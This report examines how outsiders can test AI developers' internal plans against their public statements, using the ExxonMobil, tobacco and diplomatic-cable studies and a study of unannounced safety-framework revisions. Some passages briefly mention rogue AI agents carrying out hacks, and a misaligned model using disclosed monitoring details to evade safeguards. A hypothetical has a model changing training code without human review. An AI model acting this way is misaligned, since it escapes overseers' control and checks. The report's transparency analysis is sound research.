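# Transparency mechanisms for checking AI developers' internal plans against their public statements

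## Internal plans, public statements and the gaps between them

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. These companies, known as frontier developers, say much about their plans in published safety policies, interviews, testimony to legislatures, and filings with courts and regulators. Outsiders can seldom see the internal plans they would need to check these statements. They learn about those plans through a few channels, including comparisons of published documents, requests for government records, legally required disclosures, lawsuits, employees' accounts and leaks.

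The question has grown more pressing because some of the most important work at these companies never becomes a product. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report drawing on more than two dozen sources, states that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and that an Anthropic mathematician used one of them to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Customers and independent testers can examine released models themselves, but for unreleased ones they depend largely on what the developer chooses to tell them.

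An internal plan is a course of action that people with authority in a company have adopted or are seriously preparing. It need not be written down. If a chief executive and a head of research agree over lunch to keep the next model in-house, the company has a plan that no search of its files would find. A public statement is anything a company tells outsiders about its aims or conduct, from an offhand answer in an interview to a legal filing checked by lawyers.

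### Official and operative goals

Sociologists were studying the gap between what organisations announce and what they do long before AI companies existed. In a 1961 paper, *The Analysis of Goals in Complex Organizations*, the sociologist Charles Perrow distinguished official goals from operative goals. Official goals, according to OpenStax's textbook chapter *Goals or Outcome Statements*, are the general aims that appear in an organisation's charter, annual reports and public statements. Operative goals are the ends the organisation pursues through its actual decisions and spending.

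In his essay *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, the management scholar Steven Kerr (1995) borrowed Perrow's description of official goals as "purposely vague and general". Kerr observed that official goals offend nobody, whereas operative goals specify where the money will come from and which other goals will go unmet. In his example, voters say they want detailed programmes but desert the candidates who explain how they would pay for them, so most candidates stay with official goals until the election is over. A frontier developer arguably faces a similar incentive. A pledge to make AI safe and useful carries little risk, while a published figure for the share of its computing power that goes to safety research would give investors and critics something to attack.

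Perrow's example, in his part of *Organizations*, an encyclopedia entry by Blau, Perrow and colleagues, was a general hospital. Control of the hospital passed from its trustees to its doctors and then to its administrators. Its official statements changed only gradually, while its effective policies changed a great deal: it moved from serving poor Jewish patients to serving middle-class patients, Jewish and gentile, put more into research relative to teaching, and began to compete with non-Jewish hospitals, which it had previously avoided. Someone who read only the official statements would have missed most of these changes, though Perrow gives no indication that anyone lied.

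Two of Perrow's cautions apply to AI companies. Researchers can infer a goal from what officials say, what employees report or what the organisation does, and the answer will depend on which evidence they use. Perrow also treated organisations as coalitions of interest groups whose goals may compete, so a company may have several plans with different backers rather than a single plan.

### Five situations that look alike

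An AI company's internal document can seem to contradict its public statements for at least five reasons. The examples below use an invented developer, Larkfield.

When a company's plans and public statements differ, outsiders usually suspect deliberate concealment. For example, in February, Larkfield's executives decide that from April a model will change the company's training code with no human check. In March they publish a post saying that engineers review every such change and will continue to. The people who approve the post know about the February decision.

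The plan may also have changed after the statement. Larkfield announces in January that it will release a model in June, discovers in April that the model can break into corporate networks, and cancels the release. The announcement was true in January. Plans in this industry do change that quickly. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Anthropic and OpenAI had paused training after a series of hacks by rogue AI agents. Such a pause would make any earlier training schedule out of date, even if nobody had been dishonest. However, this explanation becomes less convincing if a company keeps repeating the old statement after the plan has changed.

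Disagreement inside the company can produce documents that look just as damning. Larkfield's head of safety writes a memo urging the company to stop training larger models, the head of sales circulates slides that assume a spring launch, and the chief executive has yet to decide. Either document alone could be mistaken for a secret plan. Mills describes a real dispute of this kind, in which people at Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere in the field debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use instead of releasing them, and whether to train new models at all. Mills does not say that any company had adopted either course. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

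Some promises are too vague to be commitments. Larkfield's website promises to share the benefits of AI widely, and the company later sells its best model only to large firms. The promise was an official goal in Perrow's sense. It specified no price, date or group of users, so almost any conduct would have been compatible with it, though critics may feel cheated.

Finally, a company may keep a plan confidential without saying anything misleading. A reporter asks Larkfield when its next training run will begin, and the company declines to answer. In a real and much weightier case, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced jointly on 5 December 2026 that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.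 Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic uncover encryption weaknesses in cryptography using unreleased AI* noted that they withheld their testing methods and the exact timing of the discoveries. Readers of such an announcement at least know that something has been withheld, and roughly why.

Confidentiality is sometimes hard to distinguish from concealment. If Larkfield truthfully says that it has no plans to release a model this year, but omits that the model already runs most of its research, the statement is accurate and will still mislead many listeners.

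### Five tests for a real gap

To establish that an internal plan really did conflict with a public statement, an investigator has to show five things.

1. **An authentic document.** The record is genuine, unaltered and complete enough to read in context. For a plan that nobody wrote down, first-hand testimony that other evidence corroborates may have to serve instead.
2. **An author with authority.** The person who wrote or approved the document could commit the company to the action. A memo from one side of an internal argument usually fails here.
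3. **A plan rather than a proposal.** People with authority had adopted the course of action or were seriously preparing it. A budget, assigned staff, a deadline or a recorded approval would all be good signs.
4. **A statement on the same matter.** The company said something about the same action, definite enough for the plan to contradict it. Vague promises fail this test, and so does a plain refusal to comment.
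5. **Overlapping dates.** The plan was in force when the company made or repeated the statement. This excludes plans that changed afterwards.

In September 2026, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Reportedly Considered Deals With China and Russia and Courted Kanye West* relayed another report that OpenAI had considered partnerships with China and Russia before Dario Amodei left the company and went on to lead Anthropic. This does not meet test 1 because it is a secondhand account. Even if the account is accurate, it does not settle test 3, because a company can consider a deal without beginning to prepare one.

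Evidence that passes all five tests establishes a gap but does not prove concealment. A communications team that did not know about the February decision might have written Larkfield's March post. Proving deceit requires further evidence, such as a message showing that whoever approved the post knew it was false. A failed test does not clear the company either, since it may only mean that the wrong document was checked.

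### The kinds of plan at issue

Six kinds of plan matter most: schedules for training and releasing models; internal deployment (a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before or without public release); the automation of AI research; changes to safety commitments; corporate structure; and deals with governments. Some of these are much easier for an outsider to notice than others.

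Release plans are the easiest to check, since the release eventually confirms or refutes them. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said in September 2026 that it would soon release its Astra model broadly but at first limit the most powerful cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers. Customers could soon see whether it had done so.

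*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that external deployment generates signals outsiders can observe, while internal deployment does not. The details that would reveal a plan to automate research are especially hard to see from outside. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) list some of them: the share of computing power used to run internal models, how long those models work without human steering, and the proportion of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews. A developer could alter all three without visibly changing its products.

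In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 participants clearly addressed what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep the models internal, and 20% expected public deployment. This is a small sample of opinion, and participants also named pressures in the other direction, including the wish to make money from new capabilities, insiders who leak milestones and a culture of boasting. A company could also sell a weaker version and keep the full model for itself, in which case the public launch would be poor evidence of what the company was running internally.

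Changes to safety commitments mostly concern the safety framework, a developer's published policy on how it will test for and respond to severe risks from its models. An undisclosed decision to loosen a framework matters because regulators and customers may rely on the published version. Plans about corporate structure, such as converting to a new legal form or selling shares, can also affect safety. Fortune noted that the September training pauses came while both companies were reportedly preparing for trillion-dollar stock market listings, and that both seemed anxious to look attentive to safety without slowing so much that they lost customers to a rival.

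When a developer makes an arrangement with a government, both may want to keep it quiet. A day after the cryptography announcement, an AFP story in Khaleej Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), relayed a New York Times report that the US National Security Agency had asked the two companies to suspend their cryptography research. The agency did not immediately respond to AFP, and the companies appeared to be continuing the work. Because a request is not an agreement, the episode is better evidence of the kind of contact that takes place than of any resulting plan.

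### Why developers keep plans secret

Developers have legitimate reasons for saying less than they know, most obviously competition. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that details of computing use can reveal a company's research strategy, or alert rivals to a new training run well before the resulting model appears. They also worry that news of one developer shifting a large share of its computing power to internal research might push others to speed up their own. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three rivals were sharing information to detect Chinese competitors who extract results from American models. That case concerns model outputs rather than plans, but it suggests that the commercial worry is more than a pretext.

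Security is another reason to withhold some information. A full description of how a company guards and monitors its models would help an intruder, and Charnock and colleagues note that a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could use the same information to evade those safeguards. Disclosure can also enable misuse. Publishing a method for breaking widely used encryption would let criminals use it before anyone had time to replace the encryption, and OpenAI's limits on Astra's cybersecurity capabilities follow much the same reasoning.

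Protecting its reputation is another reason for a developer to keep plans secret, though it deserves less sympathy. A developer that admits to running models with little human oversight may attract regulators and bad press, so this kind of secrecy protects only the company. Outsiders can't easily tell which reason a developer is acting on.

Charnock and colleagues think that most of the legitimate concerns can be met by publishing high-level summaries, sometimes after a delay, and giving the sensitive details to regulators or trusted third parties in confidence. As a partial precedent, Anthropic has shared internal materials with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Arrangements like these give a few outsiders a much better view,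 but everyone else has to trust those inspectors, who depend on the company for access. Competition, security and misuse are reasons to withhold a plan, but a false statement about one is much harder to justify on those grounds.

### Who controls each channel

No channel gives outsiders all of a developer's internal documents. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a 2025 assessment, scored 16 companies on public information alone, so private conduct could not affect their scores. Someone always chooses what becomes visible, and that choice can introduce selection bias, the distortion that arises when the visible documents are not typical of all those that exist.

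| Channel | Who holds the information | Who can compel it | Who selects what outsiders see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of published documents | The developer; web archives hold older versions | Nobody, unless a law requires publication | The developer |
| Freedom-of-information requests (for records that public bodies hold) | Public bodies that deal with the developer | Any eligible requester, within legal exemptions; courts on appeal | Officials, sometimes after hearing the developer's objections |
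| Disclosure duties under AI laws | The developer | Regulators, within their statutory powers | The developer drafts; the law or the regulator settles what becomes public |
| Disclosure to investors | The developer | Securities regulators, where their rules apply | The developer and its lawyers |
| Lawsuits | The parties, and sometimes third parties | The opposing side, through discovery (the compulsory exchange of evidence), with a judge's backing | Lawyers choose the exhibits; the judge rules on sealing |
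| Accounts by employees and whistleblowers (insiders who report suspected wrongdoing or danger) | Current and former staff | Usually nobody; courts and legislatures can summon witnesses | The insider, and any journalist or official who passes the account on |
| Leaks (releases without the company's permission) | Anyone with a copy | Nobody | The leaker and the publisher; chance, if the leak is accidental |

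## Studies of internal documents in other industries and in government

Researchers have had access to far more internal material from oil companies, tobacco companies and the US State Department than from AI developers. Their studies are the best available guide to measuring a gap between private and public statements. They also show how easily the measurement can go wrong, because the documents became public through journalists, courts and a leak, none of which produces a random sample.

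### How Supran and Oreskes compared ExxonMobil's documents

In 2015, journalists published internal memos showing that Exxon's scientists had discussed the dangers of global warming since the late 1970s. ExxonMobil answered that the journalists had cherry-picked their quotations. It posted internal documents and a list of its scientists' publications, and challenged the public to read them all. Two Harvard researchers, Supran and Oreskes (2017), took up the challenge in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*. They compared this material with the company's advertorials (paid advertisements in the style of editorials) in the New York Times. They asked whether the company had told the public something different from what its scientists and managers were telling one another, rather than whether it had hidden its research.

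The researchers first sorted 187 documents by how easily an outsider could have read them. They then marked the passages in each document about the cause of global warming, and used those passages to label the document as acknowledging that warming was real and human-caused, expressing doubt, doing both, or taking no position. They used separate codes for positions on whether warming was serious and whether it was solvable.

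Supran and Oreskes also considered when each document was written, since doubt that was sensible in 1982 could be misleading by 1997. They excused doubts about whether the world was warming in anything written up to 1990, and doubts about human responsibility in anything written up to 1995, the years when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' scientific panel, first reached each conclusion. One author coded every document. Both then independently coded a random 36 and agreed on the overall label for 89%.

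| Type of document | Total | Took a position on the cause | Acknowledged human-caused warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed papers | 72 | 47 | 39 (83%) |
| Other publications, such as speeches and conference papers | 47 | 35 | 23 (66%) |
| Internal documents | 32 | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 3 (12%) |

The percentages leave out documents that took no position. Of the 26 advertorials that took a position, 21 (81%) expressed doubt. An internal Exxon briefing from 1982 gave a best estimate of 1.3 to 3.1°C of warming if carbon dioxide doubled, but noted that nobody could yet detect the warming. In 1997, two years after the IPCC had found a human influence on the climate, a Mobil advertorial said "we still don't know" what role man-made greenhouse gases might play.

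In 64% of the advertorials, the company also cast doubt on whether anyone could solve the problem at an acceptable cost, compared with 3% of the peer-reviewed papers. Its staff mentioned the possibility that climate limits would leave fossil fuel reserves unusable in 24 other documents, but none of the advertorials did. Few people read the technical papers, while the advertorials could reach millions. Supran and Oreskes concluded that the company had contributed to climate science and misled the public about it.

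The gap between Exxon's internal documents and its advertorials is real, but subtler than it appears from the headline figures. The 80% figure for internal documents depends on the date rule. Without that rule, only 3 of the 18 internal documents then counted were plain acknowledgements, and 11 combined acknowledgement with doubt. Exxon's staff mostly told one another that carbon dioxide would probably warm the planet and that a great deal was uncertain. The advertorials kept the uncertainty but mostly left out the probable warming.

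The internal documents and the advertorials also overlap little in time, and overlapping dates are one of the five tests for a real gap. All but two of the internal documents predate the IPCC's 1990 report, while the advertorials ran from 1989 to 2004. Readers can't establish what executives believed in 1997 from a 1982 memo alone. The peer-reviewed papers partly solve this problem, since company scientists published some in the late 1990s and early 2000s that contradicted advertorials from the same years. The evidence for human-caused warming had also grown stronger in the meantime, so the company had little reason to become less sure of it.

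A few documents show what Exxon intended to tell people rather than what it knew. In 1980 the company drew up a communications plan aimed at opinion leaders who were not scientists, and by 1988–9 the plan included emphasising the uncertainty in the science. These documents matter more than the percentages to anyone looking for an internal plan.

### ExxonMobil's objections and the authors' answers

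ExxonMobil disputed the study at once, first by arguing that a few sentences in two advertorials undercut the whole analysis. In *Yes, ExxonMobil misled the public*, Oreskes and Supran (2017) pointed out that both advertorials were already among their 187 documents and accused the company itself of cherry-picking.

Better objections came in 2020, when Vijay Swarup, an ExxonMobil vice president, published a comment in the journal that had carried the study. According to InsideClimate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research* (2020), Swarup argued that the researchers had used Mobil's public statements to show an inconsistency with Exxon's internal documents, although the two were separate companies until 1999. He also complained that the researchers had examined a tiny fraction of Mobil's advertorials, and that Greenpeace, which campaigns against ExxonMobil, had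 selected the ones they examined.

ExxonMobil also hired Kimberly Neuendorf, a communications professor, to review the study. According to Legal Newsline's *Exxon-funded analysis criticizes study that claimed company misled public about climate change*, her main complaints were that the coders knew the purpose of the research, since they were the investigators themselves and an affiliated graduate student, and that Oreskes had said on Twitter in 2015 that of course Exxon had misled the public. Neuendorf added that content analysis, the systematic coding of texts, cannot show how a statement affects its readers.

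The point about the merger is strong, because a company does not contradict itself when a competitor says something different. The internal documents in the original study came largely from Exxon, and the plan to emphasise uncertainty was also Exxon's. The advertorials of the 1990s, including the 1997 one quoted above, came from Mobil.

Supran and Oreskes (2020), in *Addendum to 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'*, responded by widening the search to 1,448 advertisements and treating the companies separately. Of the 39 advertorials from 1989 to 2004 that took a position on the cause of warming, 72% expressed doubt and 21% acknowledged human-caused warming. The original collection had therefore slightly exaggerated the contrast, but the contrast remained. More importantly, of the 16 such advertorials that the merged company ran from 2000 to 2004, 12 still expressed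 doubt. In those years, the same company was paying for the advertorials while its own scientists published papers that assumed warming was human-caused.

There is less evidence about what Mobil knew before the merger, but it is far from negligible. *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (Supran and Oreskes, 2020) cites a 1983 Mobil report which warned that burning fossil fuels could raise global temperatures, and that public alarm might lead to restrictions on their use. The original study also included a primer that Mobil co-wrote for an industry coalition in 1995, two years before it ran its most sceptical advertorials. The primer rejected contrarian arguments about climate science.

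Neuendorf's complaint about the coders is harder to answer. ExxonMobil paid for the review, which is a reason to read it warily, but that does not make the complaint wrong. Two coders who share an opinion can agree almost perfectly and still be biased in the same direction. In their favour, Supran and Oreskes published the quotations behind their codes so that anyone could recode the documents, and they say that Swarup challenged none of their findings about the original 187. They also later relied less on human judgement. *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications* (Supran and Oreskes, 2021) used algorithms to compare the wording of 180 documents, and again found that the company overemphasised some terms and topics in public and avoided others. Neuendorf is right about effects, though, because the study compared messages and did not measure what readers came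 to believe.

### Exxon's forecasts and what happened next

Numerical forecasts leave less room for argument over how documents are coded. For their 2023 paper *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes searched 32 internal documents and 72 papers for temperature forecasts. They found 16, in seven internal memos from 1977 to 1985 and five papers from 1985 to 2003. Company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of the forecasts, often with outside collaborators.

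The study compared each forecast with the temperatures that followed, up to 2019 where the forecast ran that far. It counted a forecast as accurate if any difference from the observed warming fell within the statistical uncertainty. It used two measures: warming over time, and warming relative to the extra heat that greenhouse gases trap, which allows for wrong guesses about future emissions. Depending on the measure, 63 to 83% of the forecasts were accurate. The average forecast was 0.20°C of warming per decade, plus or minus 0.04°C, about the same as academic and government scientists were predicting.

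A forecast with wide error bars passes this kind of test more easily, so the study also compared each forecast with the assumption that temperatures would not change. The company's forecasts had much smaller errors. Their accuracy doesn't show how confident an Exxon scientist felt about a forecast in 1982, or what executives intended to do about it. But it is hard to reconcile with the company's later attacks on climate modelling. The addendum by Supran and Oreskes quotes Rex Tillerson, then ExxonMobil's chief executive, calling climate models "not competent" in 2013.

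### The tobacco archive

Litigation opened a much larger collection of internal documents from the tobacco industry. In 1994 the state of Minnesota and a health insurer sued the main cigarette manufacturers and obtained millions of pages through discovery. The settlement of that case in 1998, and a wider settlement with 46 states later that year, required the companies to keep such documents open to the public. The University of California, San Francisco, has since built a searchable archive of more than 14 million documents.

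*The Toxic Effects of Cigarette Additives* (Wertz, Kyriss and colleagues, 2011) used archived internal documents to check research that Philip Morris had published on 333 additives. The company's scientists had reported no evidence of substantial toxicity. The documents showed that the scientists had changed their method of analysis after early results suggested toxicity. They had adjusted the results for the quantity of particles in the smoke, which the additives had increased. When Wertz and colleagues calculated the amount of each chemical per cigarette, as the original protocol required, they found that 15 carcinogenic chemicals had risen by 20% or more.

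This comparison is tighter than the ExxonMobil one. The private and public accounts described the same experiments by the same company, so neither a merger nor a 15-year gap could explain the difference. But it is also much narrower, because a discrepancy in one research programme is weak evidence of how often the company did the same elsewhere.

### A quarter of a million diplomatic cables

In 2010 WikiLeaks, an organisation that publishes secret documents, began releasing some 250,000 cables, or messages between the US State Department and its embassies. Gill and Spirling (2014), in *Dimensions of Diplomacy*, analysed the 163,958 that dated from 2005 onwards. To learn what the government was trying to protect, they compared the 97,465 cables that officials had marked secret or confidential with the 66,493 left unclassified. They did not compare American diplomats' private statements with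 their public ones.

Diplomats had tagged the cables by subject, which allowed Gill and Spirling to estimate how each subject affected the chance of secrecy. Cables on terrorism, military capabilities or arms control were more likely to be restricted, and cables on trade promotion or public relations were less likely to be. To control for subject, they then paired restricted and unrestricted cables from the same embassy that had exactly the same tags, and used machine learning to find the words that best distinguished the two. These were ordinary words such as "said", "told", "ambassador" and "meet", because officials were keeping conversations confidential whether or not anyone had said anything sensitive.

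Gill and Spirling call protecting sensitive subjects substantive secrecy, and protecting meetings whatever their subject procedural secrecy. The two seem to matter about equally. Guessing that every cable was restricted would be correct 59% of the time. A statistical model using only the subject tags was correct for about 79% of cables, as was one using only the 50 most predictive words. In an interview with the NYU Center for Data Science, Spirling suggested that procedural secrecy may protect sources and let diplomats build reputations for honesty and integrity. A confidential label is therefore weak evidence that a document contradicts a public position. Companies plausibly have similar habits, so a memo marked "confidential" may only record an ordinary meeting.

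Judging whether the cables revealed a gap required knowledge of the public record. While WikiLeaks was still publishing them, Deutsche Welle (2010) asked two scholars of international relations. Thomas Risse of the Free University of Berlin saw no great mismatch between what the United States said in public and what it did. Dan Reiter of Emory University thought its private and public goals were essentially similar on matters such as Iran's nuclear programme and Afghanistan. Both were struck more by the contrast between what Arab governments said in private and in public. King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia, for instance, had urged Washington to attack Iran's nuclear facilities, while most Arab states, according to Risse, said the opposite in public.

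These were quick expert judgements, with no coding scheme or count behind them. Risse pointed out that nobody could tell what the cables were a sample of. Spirling's later work partly supports this concern. Spirling told the NYU Center for Data Science that the leak was incomplete and covered some places, subjects and dates much more heavily than others. It also contained no top secret cables. If the United States had been pursuing a policy very different from its public one, the plans might well have been in the files that did not leak.

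### Whether people are more honest in private

The charge of Arab hypocrisy depends on the kings having meant what they told the Americans, which the historian Daniel Pipes disputed in the Middle East Forum's *Pouring Cold Water on WikiLeaks*. The Saudis wanted American protection, so they had good reason to echo American fears. Drawing on a survey of Middle Eastern politics since the 1930s, Pipes argued that leaders lie in public and in private, but that their public statements predict their actions better. Egypt's president Gamal Abdel Nasser, for example, told a CIA officer that the Palestine issue was unimportant and hinted to Western diplomats that Egypt might negotiate with Israel. In public he rejected any compromise, and Egypt's policy matched his public position.

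Pipes also gave an opposite example. Yasir Arafat publicly recognised Israel by signing the Oslo Accords in 1993, then called for a jihad to liberate Jerusalem in a speech at a South African mosque. Pipes took the mosque speech to be the sincere statement. On this account, the audience explains the difference, since Nasser was speaking privately to outsiders who could be useful, while Arafat was speaking to fellow Muslims. A few striking cases that Pipes chose to make a point can't establish a general rule, but they do show that the more secret of two statements isn't always the truer one.

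The same caution applies inside companies, where people often write privately to get something from a colleague. Supran and Oreskes note that when an Exxon employee wrote in 1978 that climate research would have "great public relations value", it was in a memo requesting a scientific team. The writer wanted money and was presumably naming a benefit that managers would pay for. The memo is decent evidence of what the writer thought would persuade them, but weaker evidence of why the company funded the research. An AI researcher who asks for more computing power has a similar motive to exaggerate how soon a model will automate research, and a safety team asking for more staff may describe the risks at their worst.

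An investigator can partly correct for posturing in internal documents by asking who was meant to read a document and what its author wanted from them. Authors usually have less reason to posture in records written for a routine purpose, such as a budget. Comparing a document with what people did is an even better check. Exxon's internal forecasts are convincing partly because its scientists published similar ones under their own names, where other scientists could criticize them.

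### How much one damaging document proves

Even a sincere and authentic document may be unrepresentative, because journalists and leakers look for documents that contradict a company's public statements and rarely publish ones that match.

Suppose that 1,000 developers resemble Larkfield, the invented company from the previous section, and that 100 of them systematically deceive the public. Before any document appears, Larkfield has a 10% chance of being a deceiver. Each company has 1,000 internal documents on the subjects of its public statements. At a deceiver, 200 of these contradict the statements. At an honest company, 20 do, because people write dissenting memos and drop plans. Now suppose a contradictory document from Larkfield becomes public.

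| How documents come to light | Deceivers exposed to such a document (of 100) | Honest companies exposed (of 900) | Chance that Larkfield is a deceiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| An auditor draws one document at random | 20 | 18 | 53% |
| Each contradictory document has a 1% chance of surfacing | 87 | 164 | 35% |
| Each contradictory document has a 5% chance of surfacing | 100 | 577 | 15% |

In the first row, the auditor finds a contradiction at 20% of the deceivers and 2% of the honest companies, which makes 38 companies, 20 of them deceivers. In the second row, the chance that at least one document surfaces is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, for a deceiver with 200 documents, and 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, for an honest company with 20. In the third row, leaks are so common that most honest companies have one too, so a leaked document barely changes the odds that a company is a deceiver, even though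 the same document justified serious suspicion when the auditor found it.

The number of contradictory documents that surface is more informative than whether any surface at all. If 5% of such documents surface, a deceptive company would see ten come out on average, and an honest company one. Finding only one after a hard search should therefore count in the company's favour. Finding ten would be strong evidence against it, provided that they surfaced independently. If one angry employee copied all ten from the same folder, they might be little more evidence than a single document.

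Screening the documents also helps. Many of the honest company's 20 documents would be proposals, or memos by people with no authority, and would fail the tests for a real gap. If the tests removed 18 of those 20 and half of the deceiver's 200, then at the 5% leak rate, a single leaked document that passed would raise the chance of deceit from 10% to about 53%, as much as the auditor's random draw did.

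The ExxonMobil research avoids the worst of this problem. The researchers counted every relevant advertorial they could find, and ExxonMobil itself had posted 22 of the 32 internal documents and supplied the list of publications. That list may be biased, because a company defending its record in climate science has reason to select its most orthodox papers, which would make the gap between its publications and its advertorials look wider.

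### From finished cases to plans in progress

All this research came late. Journalists published Exxon's memos in 2015, up to 38 years after its scientists wrote them, and checking their forecasts required decades of temperature records. A frontier developer could adopt, carry out and replace a plan to automate its research within a year or two.

Checking a company's plans also differs from what Supran and Oreskes did, which was mostly to measure what Exxon's staff knew about a physical fact. They could judge both the private and the public statements against the IPCC's findings, but there is no comparable standard for an internal plan. The nearest equivalent is what the company later does, which comes too late for anyone hoping to object beforehand, and a plan that the company abandons may leave no outward trace. While a plan is still in progress, outsiders are also likely to have one or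 two documents rather than 187, and selection bias distorts findings most when there are so few.

Some of these methods can still be used to study AI developers. Researchers can compare accounts of the same project, as Wertz and colleagues did, and analyze each company separately. They can give the coding to people who have not already announced a conclusion. Before any internal documents become available, they can also record each definite public statement with its date and decide what would contradict it.

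## Comparing developers' public documents over time

Outsiders can compare a developer's current policies with its older ones, check whether the developer told readers about the changes, and see whether its later conduct matches its promises. These comparisons give only indirect evidence of internal plans. A company normally decides to change a commitment before it publishes the new wording, so the publication date is the latest that decision is likely to have been made.

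Safety frameworks are well suited to comparison over time because developers write them as commitments and usually number the versions. Twelve developers have published one, most of them after companies promised to at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. California and the EU now impose legal duties on developers that revise these documents, so small changes in wording can matter.

### How Zhu measured undisclosed changes

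Few people will read two long policies side by side, so most depend on the developer's own summary of what is new. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026), a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how much these summaries leave out. Zhu collected 43 framework versions from the twelve developers and each developer's account of each revision. Some developers published a changelog or an announcement post. Anthropic often published a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit.

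The 43 versions include nine files that developers had replaced without changing the version label. Most of these replacements only fixed typos or links. But Meta deleted the words "match or" from the description of the models its framework covered, so the framework no longer covered models that equalled the most advanced ones without surpassing them.

Seven developers had issued at least two labelled versions. From these, Zhu chose twelve pairs of consecutive versions without redlines and traced 710 commitments across them. The commitments ranged from practices the company "must" follow to ones it "may" consider. Zhu recorded whether the new version kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or introduced each commitment, or moved it to another document. A change was material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how binding it was, what the company would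 disclose or what would follow from a test result. If a commitment became stronger in one respect and weaker in another, Zhu counted it as weakened.

Zhu then asked what someone who had read only the developer's account would know about each material change.

| Code | What the reader would know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | That the commitment changed, and in which direction | Meta stated in its changelog that its response to a "high" risk model had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" |
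| Partially announced | That the commitment, or a group including it, changed, but not how | Microsoft cut its framework reviews from every six months to at least every twelve, and wrote only that it was "adjusting the update cadence" |
| Silent | Nothing about this change | OpenAI reduced a commitment to outside research and government access to a discretionary clause, and mentioned this in none of its twelve changelog items |

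If a revision contains M material changes, of which P are partially announced and S are silent, then:

strict silent revision rate = (S + P) ÷ M

lenient silent revision rate = S ÷ M

The strict rate counts a vague mention as no disclosure, so it suits readers who were relying on a particular commitment, while the lenient rate is for those who only need a hint about where to look.

Anthropic's April 2026 revision of its framework, from version 3.0 to 3.1, shows how the rates work. Zhu traced this pair separately, as a test of redlines. Of the 61 commitments across the two versions, Anthropic kept 56, weakened four and added one. All five material changes appear in the redline, so both rates are zero.

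Anthropic also published a changelog and a short version-history entry. Together, these fully described three of the five changes and partially described a fourth, about how Anthropic uses internal feedback on its Risk Reports (regular assessments of the dangers from its models). They did not mention the fifth. Without the redline, the strict rate, which includes the partially described change, is (1 + 1) ÷ 5, or 40%, and the lenient rate is 1 ÷ 5, or 20%.

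The silent change was to the comparison that determines whether an internal model falls within the scope of a Risk Report, so it affects what outsiders will learn about internal deployment. Even the redline had limits, because it showed 15 edited passages, six of them purely editorial, and Anthropic did not explain anywhere the direction of the fourth and fifth changes.

### What the comparison found

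For eight of the twelve pairs, the developer published an account of its revisions. Those pairs contained 392 material changes, of which 134 were partially announced and 118 were silent. The strict rate, which counts both groups, was 64%, and the lenient rate, which counts only silent changes, was 30%. The other four pairs were all from xAI, which published no account of any of its revisions. Those pairs have no rate, so the headline figures leave out the developer that explained least.

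A company can publish a long, frank explanation of its most controversial decision and still leave out many smaller changes. When Anthropic released version 3.0 in February 2026, it published more than 14,000 words about the revision and explained why it was giving up its promise to pause on its own if it could not meet its safety standards. Yet 58 of the 86 material changes counted as silent under the strict standard, and 27 under the lenient one. For example, Anthropic did not mention that it had dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Developers that listed more separate changes tended to have lower rates of silent changes, but eight pairs are too few to establish a pattern.

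Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. This figure excludes 173 new commitments. Counting all of them as strengthenings would lower the share to 48%. That is probably too generous, because some may require very little of the company, but the frameworks were gaining commitments as well as losing them.

Developers were also less likely to make clear when a commitment had become weaker than when it had become stronger. On the strict standard, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient standard, the figures were 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so developers mentioned the two kinds of change about equally often.

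For example, one of Google DeepMind's thresholds applied when AI substantially accelerated progress in AI development, "e.g. 2x", from the rates of 2020–2024. In the next version, the company removed the number and referred only to "historical rates". It said it had "sharpened" its definitions, which would lead most people to expect a more precise threshold.

### How reliable the figures are

A Claude model did the first round of coding. Zhu then checked 244 of the 710 rows individually, and later re-examined 249 rows on which repeated runs of the model had disagreed with the existing codes. No other human coded the documents independently. Zhu had also written the coding rules and had a hypothesis about the result, so Neuendorf's complaint about the ExxonMobil study applies even more here. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is also one of the developers studied, though nothing in the results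 suggests that this helped the company.

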